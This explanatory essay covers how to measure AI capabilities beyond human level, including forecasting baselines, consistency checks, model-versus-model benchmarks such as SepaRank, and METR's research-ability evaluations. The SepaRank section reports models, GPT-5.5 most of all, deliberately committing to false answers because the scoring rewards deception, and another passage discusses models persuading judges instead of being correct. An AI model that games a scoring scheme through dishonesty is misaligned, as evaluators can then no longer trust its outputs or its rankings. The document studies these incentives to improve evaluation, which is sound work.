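Matching this baseline is also different from matching the best individual forecaster. The institute compares each AI system with the superforecasters' median forecast, in which individual errors partly cancel out. Separately, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI systems at about 31 points in July 2026 and the top professional forecasters at 36, and predicted that the systems would catch up in about six months.

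Because of luck, it takes many questions to detect a small difference in forecasting skill. Suppose independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always gives 70% while another always gives 60%. The first is better by 0.01 points per question on average, but on any one question it either gains 0.07 points on the second or loses 0.13. After 64 questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead nearly one time in five. It takes about 340 questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a real test of an AI forecaster on 64 markets, which the test's designers acknowledged were too few to distinguish the forecaster from the market consensus.

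Waiting for events also limits what the test can cover. A forecast for 2036 will be marked long after today's models are obsolete, so a benchmark of current progress has to use near-term events. Skill at predicting next month's prices may not carry over to predicting the effects of a new technology over ten years. Researchers can avoid the wait by asking about past events and hiding later information from the model, but some of it may leak through. In one such test, an AI system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111 (lower is better), but 1.65% of the system's search results contained leaks. A few leaked answers could explain the system's small lead.

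### Reaching the outcome without the ability

A good outcome is strong evidence of ability only if there was no easier way to reach it. On ForecastBench's market questions, a system can copy the current market price, which is given to forecasters and already combines the judgements of many people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August did worse than this price, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, if 500 forecasters were exactly as accurate as the price, about 25 of them would still appear better in a test at the usual 5% level.

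A Cassi AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market price. A score near theirs on market questions could come from excellent judgement or from copying the price, so the price is a better baseline than zero. Forecasters show their own ability only by beating the price or by doing well on questions where they have no price to copy.

In MirrorCode, models could take the easier way of recalling a program's code, which they have probably seen in training because the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memory can't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. Programs whose code had never been public would make a cleaner test. Other shortcuts seem well guarded, since a model that Epoch AI told to cheat found no way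 to do so.

The setup error in Zero Energy is harder to classify, because exploiting other people's mistakes is part of the skill the test was meant to measure. But this error let the models reach internal systems without breaking through the outer defences, so their success doesn't show that they could have broken through. In the next version, the institute plans to test breaking in separately from attacking internal systems, with some runs starting outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

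## Models that examine one another

Researchers can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but much important work never has an outcome they can check. If a court refuses a suspect bail, nobody learns whether the suspect would have committed a crime if released. Without an outcome or an answer key, researchers can still compare a model's answers with each other or with other models' answers. Two answers that contradict each other can't both be right, and people can often see the contradiction without knowing the right answer.

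### Contradictions as evidence of error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. They look for related questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are questions, and f(x) is the model's answer to question x. P is a relation between the questions that people can check, and Q is the relation that must then hold between the answers. For example, if one question asks for the probability of an event and another for the probability that it won't happen, the answers must add up to 100%. If a model's answers are 70% and 60%, the total is 30 points too high, so at least one forecast is off by at least 15 points, though nobody can tell which.

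The method works even on systems that no person can beat. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 such positions and found that Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of them (0.09%). Leela also produced a pair of estimates that even a beginner could see were contradictory. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder, and once it was played, Leela put Black's chance at 0%.

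Consistency is less useful as a measure of how good a system is. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite, but its forecasts are uninformative. Developers can also remove one kind of contradiction without making a model more reliable. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases. When Fluri and colleagues prompted it to consider both questions together, that figure fell to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less consistent.

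Contradictions can still expose serious faults. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to a suspect but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record. But Fluri and colleagues warn that a system may pass every check and still be wrong.

### Refutation in place of an answer key

Other models may find errors that a model's own answers don't reveal. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Samuele Marro and colleagues build a benchmark from such attacks. They designed it for what they call the post-comprehension regime, in which ordinary benchmarks can no longer measure the progress of leading models because at least one of four conditions holds:

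- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- There are no reference answers that people can verify in practice.
- People can't assess a whole answer.
- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people can't tell a hard question from a vague or faulty one.

The first three conditions correspond to the three ceilings described earlier: no hard tasks, no trusted answers and no trusted marking. The fourth undermines solvability filters because their reviewers have to make that distinction.

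Marro and colleagues call their method critique-resilient benchmarking. It has four steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may attack them, and one successful objection removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question.
3. The author accepts this answer or alleges a specific fault in it. The two models may then debate the allegation for up to five turns each.
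4. The models not involved vote on the allegation. If they disagree, a person decides.

An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds. People settle only narrow points, such as whether a proposed counterexample contradicts one step of a proof.

In one dispute, an answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator, and the model that wrote it admitted the mistake. All the judges upheld the objection except GPT-3.5, which rejected it, apparently mistaking the admission for a successful defence. That one vote sent the dispute to a person, who could settle it by looking up two definitions.

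### Ratings from eight models

The results of these contests give each model two ratings, one as an answerer and one as an examiner:

P(answerer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a − d)))

Here b is the answering model's strength, a is the strength of the question's author as an examiner, and d is how much harder this question is than the author's usual question. If b = 2, a = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the answering model has a 73% chance of winning. If the same author writes a harder question with d = 1.5, the chance falls to 50%.

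This is the Rasch model with a + d as the difficulty, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard beforehand. The examiner's rating combines two skills, writing hard questions and spotting errors. When an answer passes, the question may have been easy or the examiner may have missed a mistake, and the result is the same in both cases.

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, and 271 of the 352 questions survived the first step. The other seven models then attempted each surviving question, and the answerers won 1,226 of the 1,897 contests. People had to settle only 44 of the disputes about these answers, because the model judges agreed on the rest.

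The answerers' ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions written by people. Four of the eight models scored above 80% on all three competitions, and the other four scored below 30%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each at random would average a correlation of 0.76. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the method can rank the strongest models, which a test beyond human ability has to do.

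The researchers could not test the method on questions beyond human understanding, so they used weak models as a stand-in for people. They replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn and recalculated the ratings. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00. Even GPT-3.5, which answered only about 16% of the questions correctly, produced the same ranking as the human adjudicators.

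This is a sensible trial run for having people judge superhuman systems, but people had decided so few contests that replacing the adjudicators could not have changed the ranking much. In a second analysis, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, agreed with 88% to 96% of the eight models' critiques. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the accompanying statistics imply that nearly all of it was on the same verdict, and a critic that always gave that verdict would have scored about as well.

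### A solvability filter run by models

A question enters this benchmark only if the model that wrote it can defend its answer when other models challenge it. This rule is a solvability filter with models as reviewers. In the experiment, it probably removed mostly broken questions. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only eight of the 44 fields, even with up to five attempts at each, while the four strongest models succeeded in all 44. But the rule would also exclude an open problem unless the model that posed it could solve it.

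A ceiling set by models has a clear advantage over one set by people because it rises as models improve. It still limits what the strongest model can show. That model doesn't answer its own questions, and a weaker model has already answered every question it does face. It can show its lead only by writing questions that its rivals can't answer, which raises a but not b. Yet Marro and colleagues advise against treating a as a measure of general capability.

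A critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check in the time allowed, for instance because it asserts a major step without justification. This stops models from hiding errors in vague prose, but a correct argument can lose to the same objection if reviewers need more explanation than it gives. Reviewers' understanding then limits the test, as human understanding does when people select the tasks.

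Removing the hardest items from a test can be reasonable even when models write the items. *RankJudge* (2026), a method for generating tests of AI judges, drops the most difficult items because a human audit found the most labelling errors among them. This has the same drawback as with SWE-bench Verified.

### Why surviving criticism is not proof

An answer that nobody refutes may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing unrefuted answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Only three of 1,570 pairs from the four strongest models were incompatible.

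The researchers take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers remain as models improve. It would also happen if strong models increasingly made the same mistakes, because two identical wrong answers don't contradict each other. A panel of judges doesn't necessarily help. If six judges each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, all six will be wrong in about one in a million cases. If they all learned the same false belief from similar training data, they will all be wrong together 10% of the time, and no person will review the verdict because it was unanimous.

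One remedy is to give more reliable judges more influence. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates each judge's reliability along with the quality of the models being compared. It warns that giving equal weight to judges of unequal reliability can produce a wrong ranking that appears more certain as data is added. But the framework estimates reliability from the judges' own verdicts, so it can't detect an error that they all share.

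Models may also learn to persuade judges instead of giving correct answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies this problem in judges that have no reference answer. One of its safeguards hides the model's answer from the judge. The judge solves the problem itself and accepts the model's answer only if the two answers match. This removes the chance to persuade, but the judge then accepts only answers it can find on its own, so its ability limits how much capability the method can measure.

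### SepaRank, a test without a judge

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes SepaRank, a test that uses no judges. A model called the proposer writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Several other models, the solvers, each estimate the probability that the committed answer is "yes". The proposer scores higher when the solvers disagree, on the theory that a question that divides them reveals differences in ability.

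arxiviq, in *measuring intelligence beyond human*, gives the scoring rules as follows:

Proposer's reward = 4 × (1/m) × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Solver's loss = (pᵢ − y)²

Each of the m solvers gives a probability pᵢ to "yes", and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. The proposer's committed answer y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The first formula is four times the variance of the solvers' probabilities, so it is 0 when they all give the same probability and 1 when half are certain of "yes" and half of "no". The second is the Brier score, as used on ForecastBench, but with y in place of the actual outcome.

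One of the questions in the experiment was whether Windsor, in Canada, lies farther south than Detroit. It does. The table gives invented answers from five solvers:

| Solver | Probability of "yes" | Loss if the proposer committed to "yes" | Loss if the proposer committed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
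| 5 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The average probability is 0.6 and the variance is 0.112, so the proposer's reward is 0.45, whichever answer it committed to. Each round, SepaRank scores every model's proposer reward and solver loss relative to those of the other models, then averages the two scores, with a lower loss giving a better score.

The scoring is meant to give no reward for puzzles that depend on information only the proposer has. If the question is whether the proposer has picked an odd number, sensible solvers all answer 50%, so the variance of their answers is zero and the proposer scores zero. A question about a huge number's factors, which only the proposer knows, should score zero for the same reason.

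This protection depends on solvers giving probabilities near 50% when they have no basis for an answer. If four solvers give 50% and an overconfident fifth gives 100%, the proposer earns 0.16 for a meaningless question. GPT-4o-mini was overconfident. It favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time, and its average loss was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always giving 50%.

Even well-calibrated solvers can disagree on a question that doesn't measure their ability. One proposer asked, "Is your player name one of the following five names", and listed them. If two of five solvers are on the list and all five answer truthfully with certainty, the proposer scores 0.96, almost the maximum. A shrewd solver would ignore its own name and predict the proposer's commitment, as GPT-5.5 did with a similar question, but this would show only skill at anticipating an opponent.

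The scoring also rewards proposers little for writing questions that only the best model can answer. If one solver is certain of the correct answer and the other four assign it 50%, the reward is again 0.16. A question that splits the panel three to two, with every solver certain, earns six times as much. Han and colleagues partly correct for this by choosing successful models more often as solvers, which strengthens the incentive to find questions that divide the leading models.

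SepaRank has no solvability filter, so a proposer can submit a question that it can't answer. Its committed answer is then an unreliable answer key, and a solver that answers correctly loses points when the key is wrong.

### Eleven models and the reward for false answers

The post *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale* describes an experiment in which 11 models played ten games of 20 rounds each. In each round, every model put one question to five of the others. In one version of the experiment, proposers wrote questions in ordinary language. In the other, they wrote short Python programs, and solvers had to predict whether the committed output was 0 or 1.

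GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. SepaRank results had a 0.94 correlation with the models' average score on other benchmarks. For individual benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.61 on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test, to 0.95 on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The researchers stress that their confidence intervals are wide. They also ran the models with as little reasoning as possible to save money, so the results don't show the models' best performance.

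In the Python version, anyone can check a proposer's commitment by running the program. Proposers committed to the true output 87% of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times the proposer reward of true ones. This is probably because some solvers worked out the program's output, while others predicted the opposite in anticipation of a false commitment. A false commitment also increases the losses of rivals that got the program right, which improves the proposer's relative ranking.

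GPT-5.5, the winner, was also the least honest. According to arxiviq, it committed to a false answer 41% of the time. One of its programs used a quirk of Python in which the special value NaN does not equal itself, but a list containing NaN can equal itself. GPT-5.5 committed to the right output for this program in one game and the wrong output in another. If the average advantage of lying applied to GPT-5.5, mixing true and false answers raised its proposer reward by about 57% over complete honesty.

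This incentive also worked against Claude Opus 4.8, which had the third-lowest loss as a solver but finished fifth in the Python version. It was honest in 97.5% of its commitments, and 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which explained the computation. Helpful programs like these are easy for every solver, so they don't separate the solvers by ability. Anyone who read the ranking as a measure of intelligence would mark the model down for behaviour that people generally want.

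The researchers could fix this for programs by scoring solvers against the program's actual output. Questions in ordinary language have no output to check against, and proposers soon learned to copy questions that had worked. arxiviq reports that duplicates rose from 3% of these questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. Copying reduces the new evidence in each round and rewards models for questions that other models wrote.

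*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, a scoring method that gives models a stronger incentive to answer honestly. It scores each model by how much its answer helps an observer predict the other models' answers. For example, if the observer gives another model's actual answer a probability of 50% before seeing the first model's answer and 80% after, the first model receives a score of log(0.8/0.5). As long as the others answer honestly, no model can raise its expected score by lying. But because the score depends on how well the answers predict one another, models that share a false belief can still score well.

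### How far above people?

Both methods rank models relative to the others in the pool. In the formula for critique-resilient benchmarking, only the difference b − a − d matters, and adding the same number to every b and every a leaves it unchanged. Marro and colleagues set the average b to zero by convention. If all the models became more capable at the same rate, their ratings could stay the same. Keeping old models in the pool would reveal that progress, but it wouldn't show where people belong on the scale, because neither experiment included people as contestants.

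People could answer the questions too. If a model's b were four units higher than the best person's, the model would succeed 98% of the time on questions that the person answers correctly half the time. This comparison is useful, but it works only while people can answer some of the questions. Once they fail every question in the pool, the results give only a lower bound on the gap.

*Measuring Above-Human Intelligence* (Romero, 2026) instead proposes a scale based on people that defines each level of difficulty by the share of the world's population that would succeed. A level that one person in a million can reach therefore has a clear meaning, unlike a rank among 11 models. But nobody can reach the levels above the best person's, so the scale depends on extrapolation there.

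A scale can also have a zero that doesn't depend on any population. *Artificiality's First Exam* points out that when ability is inferred from test results, its scale is arbitrary, whereas bits have an absolute zero. But without human results, we can't use bits to measure how far a system exceeds people either.

### Checking a new test against old ones

The main evidence that SepaRank measures ability is its agreement with existing benchmarks. With only 11 models, the correlation of 0.94 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 0.99. The models also differ so widely in ability, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, that most reasonable tests would get much of the order right. Testing more models would narrow the interval, but people wrote or checked the existing benchmarks, so agreement with them shows only that SepaRank works in the range where people can set and mark questions.

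A test can pass this check and still fail above that range, as grandmasters' marks for chess programs would have. If a method's scores rose with ability up to human level and then levelled off, they could still match every older benchmark, because scores on those benchmarks level off there too.

Disagreement is no easier to interpret. If a new test ranks two models differently from older tests, it might be detecting an ability that they miss, or it might be wrong. Han and colleagues attribute the low rank of Opus 4.8 to its cooperative style, and the low ranks of Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to their reasoning settings. Both explanations are plausible, and Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did improve with reasoning switched on. But in each case the researchers assumed that the older benchmarks had ranked the models roughly correctly, which nobody can assume above human level.

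The older tests are an uncertain standard even within the human range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a test standardised on people doesn't automatically measure the same thing in AI systems. *Conclusion*, from Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measurement, adds that statistics alone can't show that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, because that also takes knowledge of the field and a theory of the ability.

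A better check, which neither experiment included, would use a field where the correct ranking of systems above human level is already known. In chess, games between engines provide that ranking. Researchers could have engines set positions for each other, with weaker engines as critics and judges, and compare the resulting ranking with the game results. By removing the strongest critics one at a time, they could measure how far a contestant can surpass its examiners before the two rankings stop matching.

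## Detecting superhuman research ability

Only some parts of research produce a result as clear as the outcome of a chess game. A system could be far better than people at tasks that a program can check and worse than them at the rest, and a single score for research ability would hide the difference.

### Four parts of a research project

Suppose a team wants to train language models more cheaply. Its work has four parts, and only one usually has an automatic check:

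| Part | Example | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Work on the training method, not on the data | None at the time; the results may show years later whether the choice was good |
| Designing a study | Decide what to vary, what to keep fixed and how often to repeat each run | Partial: a program can tell whether there are enough repeats, but not whether the comparison answers the question |
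| Carrying it out | Write the code and run it | Usually: the program runs and the trained model reaches a stated accuracy |
| Judging the result | Decide whether the gain is real and what to do next | Partial: repeats expose luck, but can't show whether the gain matters |

Most tests of AI research supply both the question and the measure of success, so they mainly cover the third part. METR tried to go further with an unpublished machine-learning problem. According to a summary page titled *METR*, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights into the problem, while Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and apply these insights.

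METR had an answer key for a creative task because people had already found the insights, and models were unlikely to have seen the work in training because it was unpublished. But the key contains only ideas that people have had, so a model that found a sixth insight, better than the five in the key, would get no credit for it unless somebody noticed it. METR also found that Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions.

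### Mythos 5 and the 38 hardest tasks

In June, METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some research and development work, to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and passed some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks and would need more hard ones.

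A failure helps set an upper bound on an ability only if the model failed because it lacked that ability. Mythos 5 sometimes failed because it misinterpreted nuanced instructions. Suppose a model fails eight of 38 tasks, five of them for that reason. Only the other three failures can help locate the limit of its technical ability, and some of those three tasks may be broken.

On a separate, more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment on the test results, the general trend and limited information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would require more time and tests.

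### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR's later evaluations relied more on a task with no maximum score, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on web text in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. Nobody has to approve of an idea or even understand it, because the training time and accuracy show whether it works. Contestants' repeated improvements had cut the record to about 86 seconds by March 2026.

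Training times vary slightly from run to run, which can mislead an AI agent that tries many changes and keeps the best result. If it tries 100 changes that do nothing, and the measured time varies by 0.4%, the best of the 100 will look about 1% faster by luck. METR (2026) saw this happen in July. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress on the speedrun, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did make real improvements.

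To compare these improvements with human work, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and spent more than $10,000 on agent runs, which gave horizons between zero and $3,000. A $3,000 horizon corresponds to cutting training time by about 1.2%, or roughly one second.

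This measure also precisely defines superhuman performance on one task as staying ahead of people at every budget, in which case the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon to report. METR notes that performance like this across all frontier AI research would amount to automated AI research by many definitions. The comparison measures both sides' resources in dollars and includes the cost of experiments, which many human baselines leave out.

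METR's own evaluations use a constrained version called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" because of its strong performance on this test, supported by Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

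In July, METR could not rule out that a strong speedrun result reflected prior exposure to the task. A developer may have trained its model on this contest, or the model may have seen later records in its training data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it trains on NanoGPT. METR's judgement about Mythos 5.2 relies heavily on this single task, so its case would be stronger with several optimisation problems, preferably including some that have never been public.

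The time allowed also matters. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest to reach the target accuracy in the fewest training steps. Each model is scored by how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record it closes. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 had closed only 41% of the gap after 24 hours, at 3,010 steps, and took 8.7 days to reach its final score of 81.7%, at 2,726 steps.

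A model that beat the human record would score more than 100%, so the test could detect it. The record in such a contest builds on the work of many people, so the score would not fairly compare the model with the best individual researcher. But the model would have found improvements that all those people had missed.

### Tasks that people have to mark

Contestants in the speedrun start with a set question and measure of success, so METR also uses judgement tasks, which have no automatic check. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of conceptual arguments with quality ratings. Three weeks later, METR (2026) used LMCA again as one of five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5.

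The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one of the two that Newsroom America describes, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are compatible if a design can clear the bar without being good enough to use.

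In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task relies on expert judgment, like asking grandmasters to mark chess moves, because nobody has an independent measure of how good a philosophical argument is. A model does well if its scores match those of trusted people.

Whether such a test can recognise a judge better than people depends on what kind of mistakes the human raters make. Suppose each rating is the argument's true quality plus an error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. A perfect judge would then have a correlation of 0.71 with any one rater. The agreement between two raters depends on how much of their error they share:

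| Share of the error that raters have in common | Correlation between two people | Correlation between a perfect judge and one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.71 |

If raters make independent mistakes, a perfect judge agrees with each of them more than they agree with one another, and the test correctly ranks it above people. If the raters share more than about 41% of their error, the test ranks the perfect judge below them. Careless marking therefore can't explain why models did worse than people, but a shared prejudice could, and philosophers who trained in the same tradition may well have some prejudices in common.

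### Whether markers could recognise a better idea

METR's researchers design evaluations for a living and would use any new design themselves, so they are well placed to judge whether it is useful to them now. Their job is also easier than the models', because recognising a good idea usually takes less skill than having it, and the designer can explain why the test would work. A researcher who can't convince competent colleagues of a good idea has a real shortcoming.

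Researchers can tell whether a new evaluation is useful only after they have built it and seen whether it separates strong models from weak ones. Until then, graders have to predict its value. If they reject a good design, nobody builds it, so nobody discovers the mistake. The same problem arises in Manheim's example of a patient who never takes the recommended medicine.

What we can conclude from a failure to find useful designs depends on the markers' skill. Suppose, hypothetically, that they examine 30 designs and find none useful. If they recognise every useful design, then probably fewer than one in ten of the model's designs are useful, because at that rate the chance of finding none is only 4%. If they recognise half of the useful designs, the same reasoning shows only that the rate is probably below one in five. If they recognise one useful design in ten, there would be a 4% chance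 of finding none even if every design were useful, so we could conclude very little from the result.

The situation of METR's markers is probably much better than that last case, because the faults people find in models' research are mostly specific and easy to explain. Mythos 5 chose the wrong measures of success, and Mythos Preview tested too few hypotheses. Anthropic found similar faults in a trial in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model overestimates how novel "minor variations to existing work" are. A marker can confirm this fault by finding the existing work.

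In the same trial, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders could be wrong about feasibility, but someone could check by trying the plans. The increase in estimated working days is less informative than it looks, because a model can add days of work to a report without improving its central idea.

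### Looking for effects on the pace of research

Ideas from AI systems may speed up research even if people can't judge them. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. An experiment with the model can help answer the first question soon after the model exists, but the second requires a record of progress over months.

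Asking researchers how much faster they work is quick but unreliable. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said the value of their work had changed by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that effect. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from Mythos Preview at around four times. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. In another Anthropic staff survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the surrounding software. Even if the respondents judged correctly, the 95% interval for the share of similar staff who hold this view is about 6% to 48%.

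Experiments don't rely on self-reports, but METR's earlier ones had their own selection effect. METR reported in February that some developers had kept work out of its study because they expected AI to speed it up. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any single task hard to define.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that solves the first problem by giving everybody the same task. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

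The figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also measures human time, not the size of the improvement. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 30. The Fable 5 group would have matched that in 4.4 hours, but might have reached only 28 minutes by the end if the easy improvements had run out. METR presents the result as a test of its method, which has the clear strength that researchers can repeat it within days of getting a new model, without rating anybody's ideas. But METR chose the question and scored the answer by running time, so a model that was excellent at choosing research questions would get no credit for it.

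### Anthropic's rate of progress

A company's rate of progress reflects every part of research, including the choice of questions. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its October 2026 assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If AI accounts for more than half of the extra progress, its contribution alone would have raised the rate to between 1.5 and 2 times the earlier rate.

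Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The report also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it would not have settled the matter.

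Evidence of this kind arrives late because each model adds only one data point to the trend. Suppose a company's capability index normally rises by one point a month, and individual models' scores vary around that trend with a standard deviation of about two points. If the rate doubles, it takes four months for a typical new model to score two standard deviations above the old trend, and a single score that high could be due to chance. People outside the company wait longer because they see only the public models. According to Mowshowitz, those models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, and the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

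Anthropic's statements illustrate the delay. On 1 September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate its research was "in line with current trends" and that the model was well below its human researchers. Later that month, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its document on Opus 5.5. METR gave a figure of about two in November. These statements need not conflict, since a model can be in line with a trend that has already become steeper.

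Counting lines of code gives an answer sooner, but it measures code output rather than research productivity. Anthropic reported that Mythos led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code. METR noted in July that code output is hard to translate into research productivity, because writing code may not be what limits research.

Even a large acceleration in research can come from AI that has only ordinary ability but works quickly. Suppose a team spends 60% of its time carrying out studies and 40% choosing questions, designing studies and judging results. If AI carries out the studies ten times as fast and the other work takes as long as before, a project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its former time, so research goes 2.2 times as fast. If carrying out studies took no time, research would still go only 2.5 times as fast.

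The team could therefore work at about twice its old rate using models with poor research judgement. If it sped up by a factor of five on the same kind of projects, AI would have to be helping with the other 40% too. But AI might do so without better judgement, because when experiments need few resources, a team can run 50 mediocre ideas instead of choosing the best one.

A capability index combines benchmark scores, and designers prefer benchmarks that a program can grade. An index can therefore show that models are improving faster on such tasks while revealing little about how well they choose research questions.

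### A real gap or a limit of the marking

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. On this reading, the poor results on METR's judgement tasks reflect a real weakness, and training methods help to explain it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can recognise success there. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes years to confirm. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short. Hong's tests of real work at Epoch AI also suggest that the weakness is real.

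The other reading is that scores on judgement tasks partly reflect what human graders can assess. If a model's judgement surpassed that of its graders, its scores on these tasks would stop rising while its speedrun scores kept rising. The gap between the two kinds of task would then widen even if the model's judgement had improved as much as its speedrun performance.

Skills are harder to train and to measure when there is no automatic way to check the results. Weaker ability and measurements that miss some of a model's ability would therefore both lower scores on open-ended tasks, and more scores of the same kind can't show which is the cause.

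For current models, the evidence favours a real gap. People can name the faults, and METR's markers could see that designs had improved over the past year, which suggests that people can still judge the models' work. That may not last, because if Opus 5.5 is already near METR's bar, the markers' own limits will matter more with each new model.

One inexpensive test is to compare scores from graders who differ in skill or in the time they have. METR could give the same anonymous designs to its most experienced researchers and to less experienced ones, or give one group a week per design and another an hour. The better graders should give lower scores than the others if the models' ideas are weak, because they find more faults, and higher scores if the ideas are too good for ordinary graders to appreciate. This works only while some people are good enough to tell weak ideas from strong ones.

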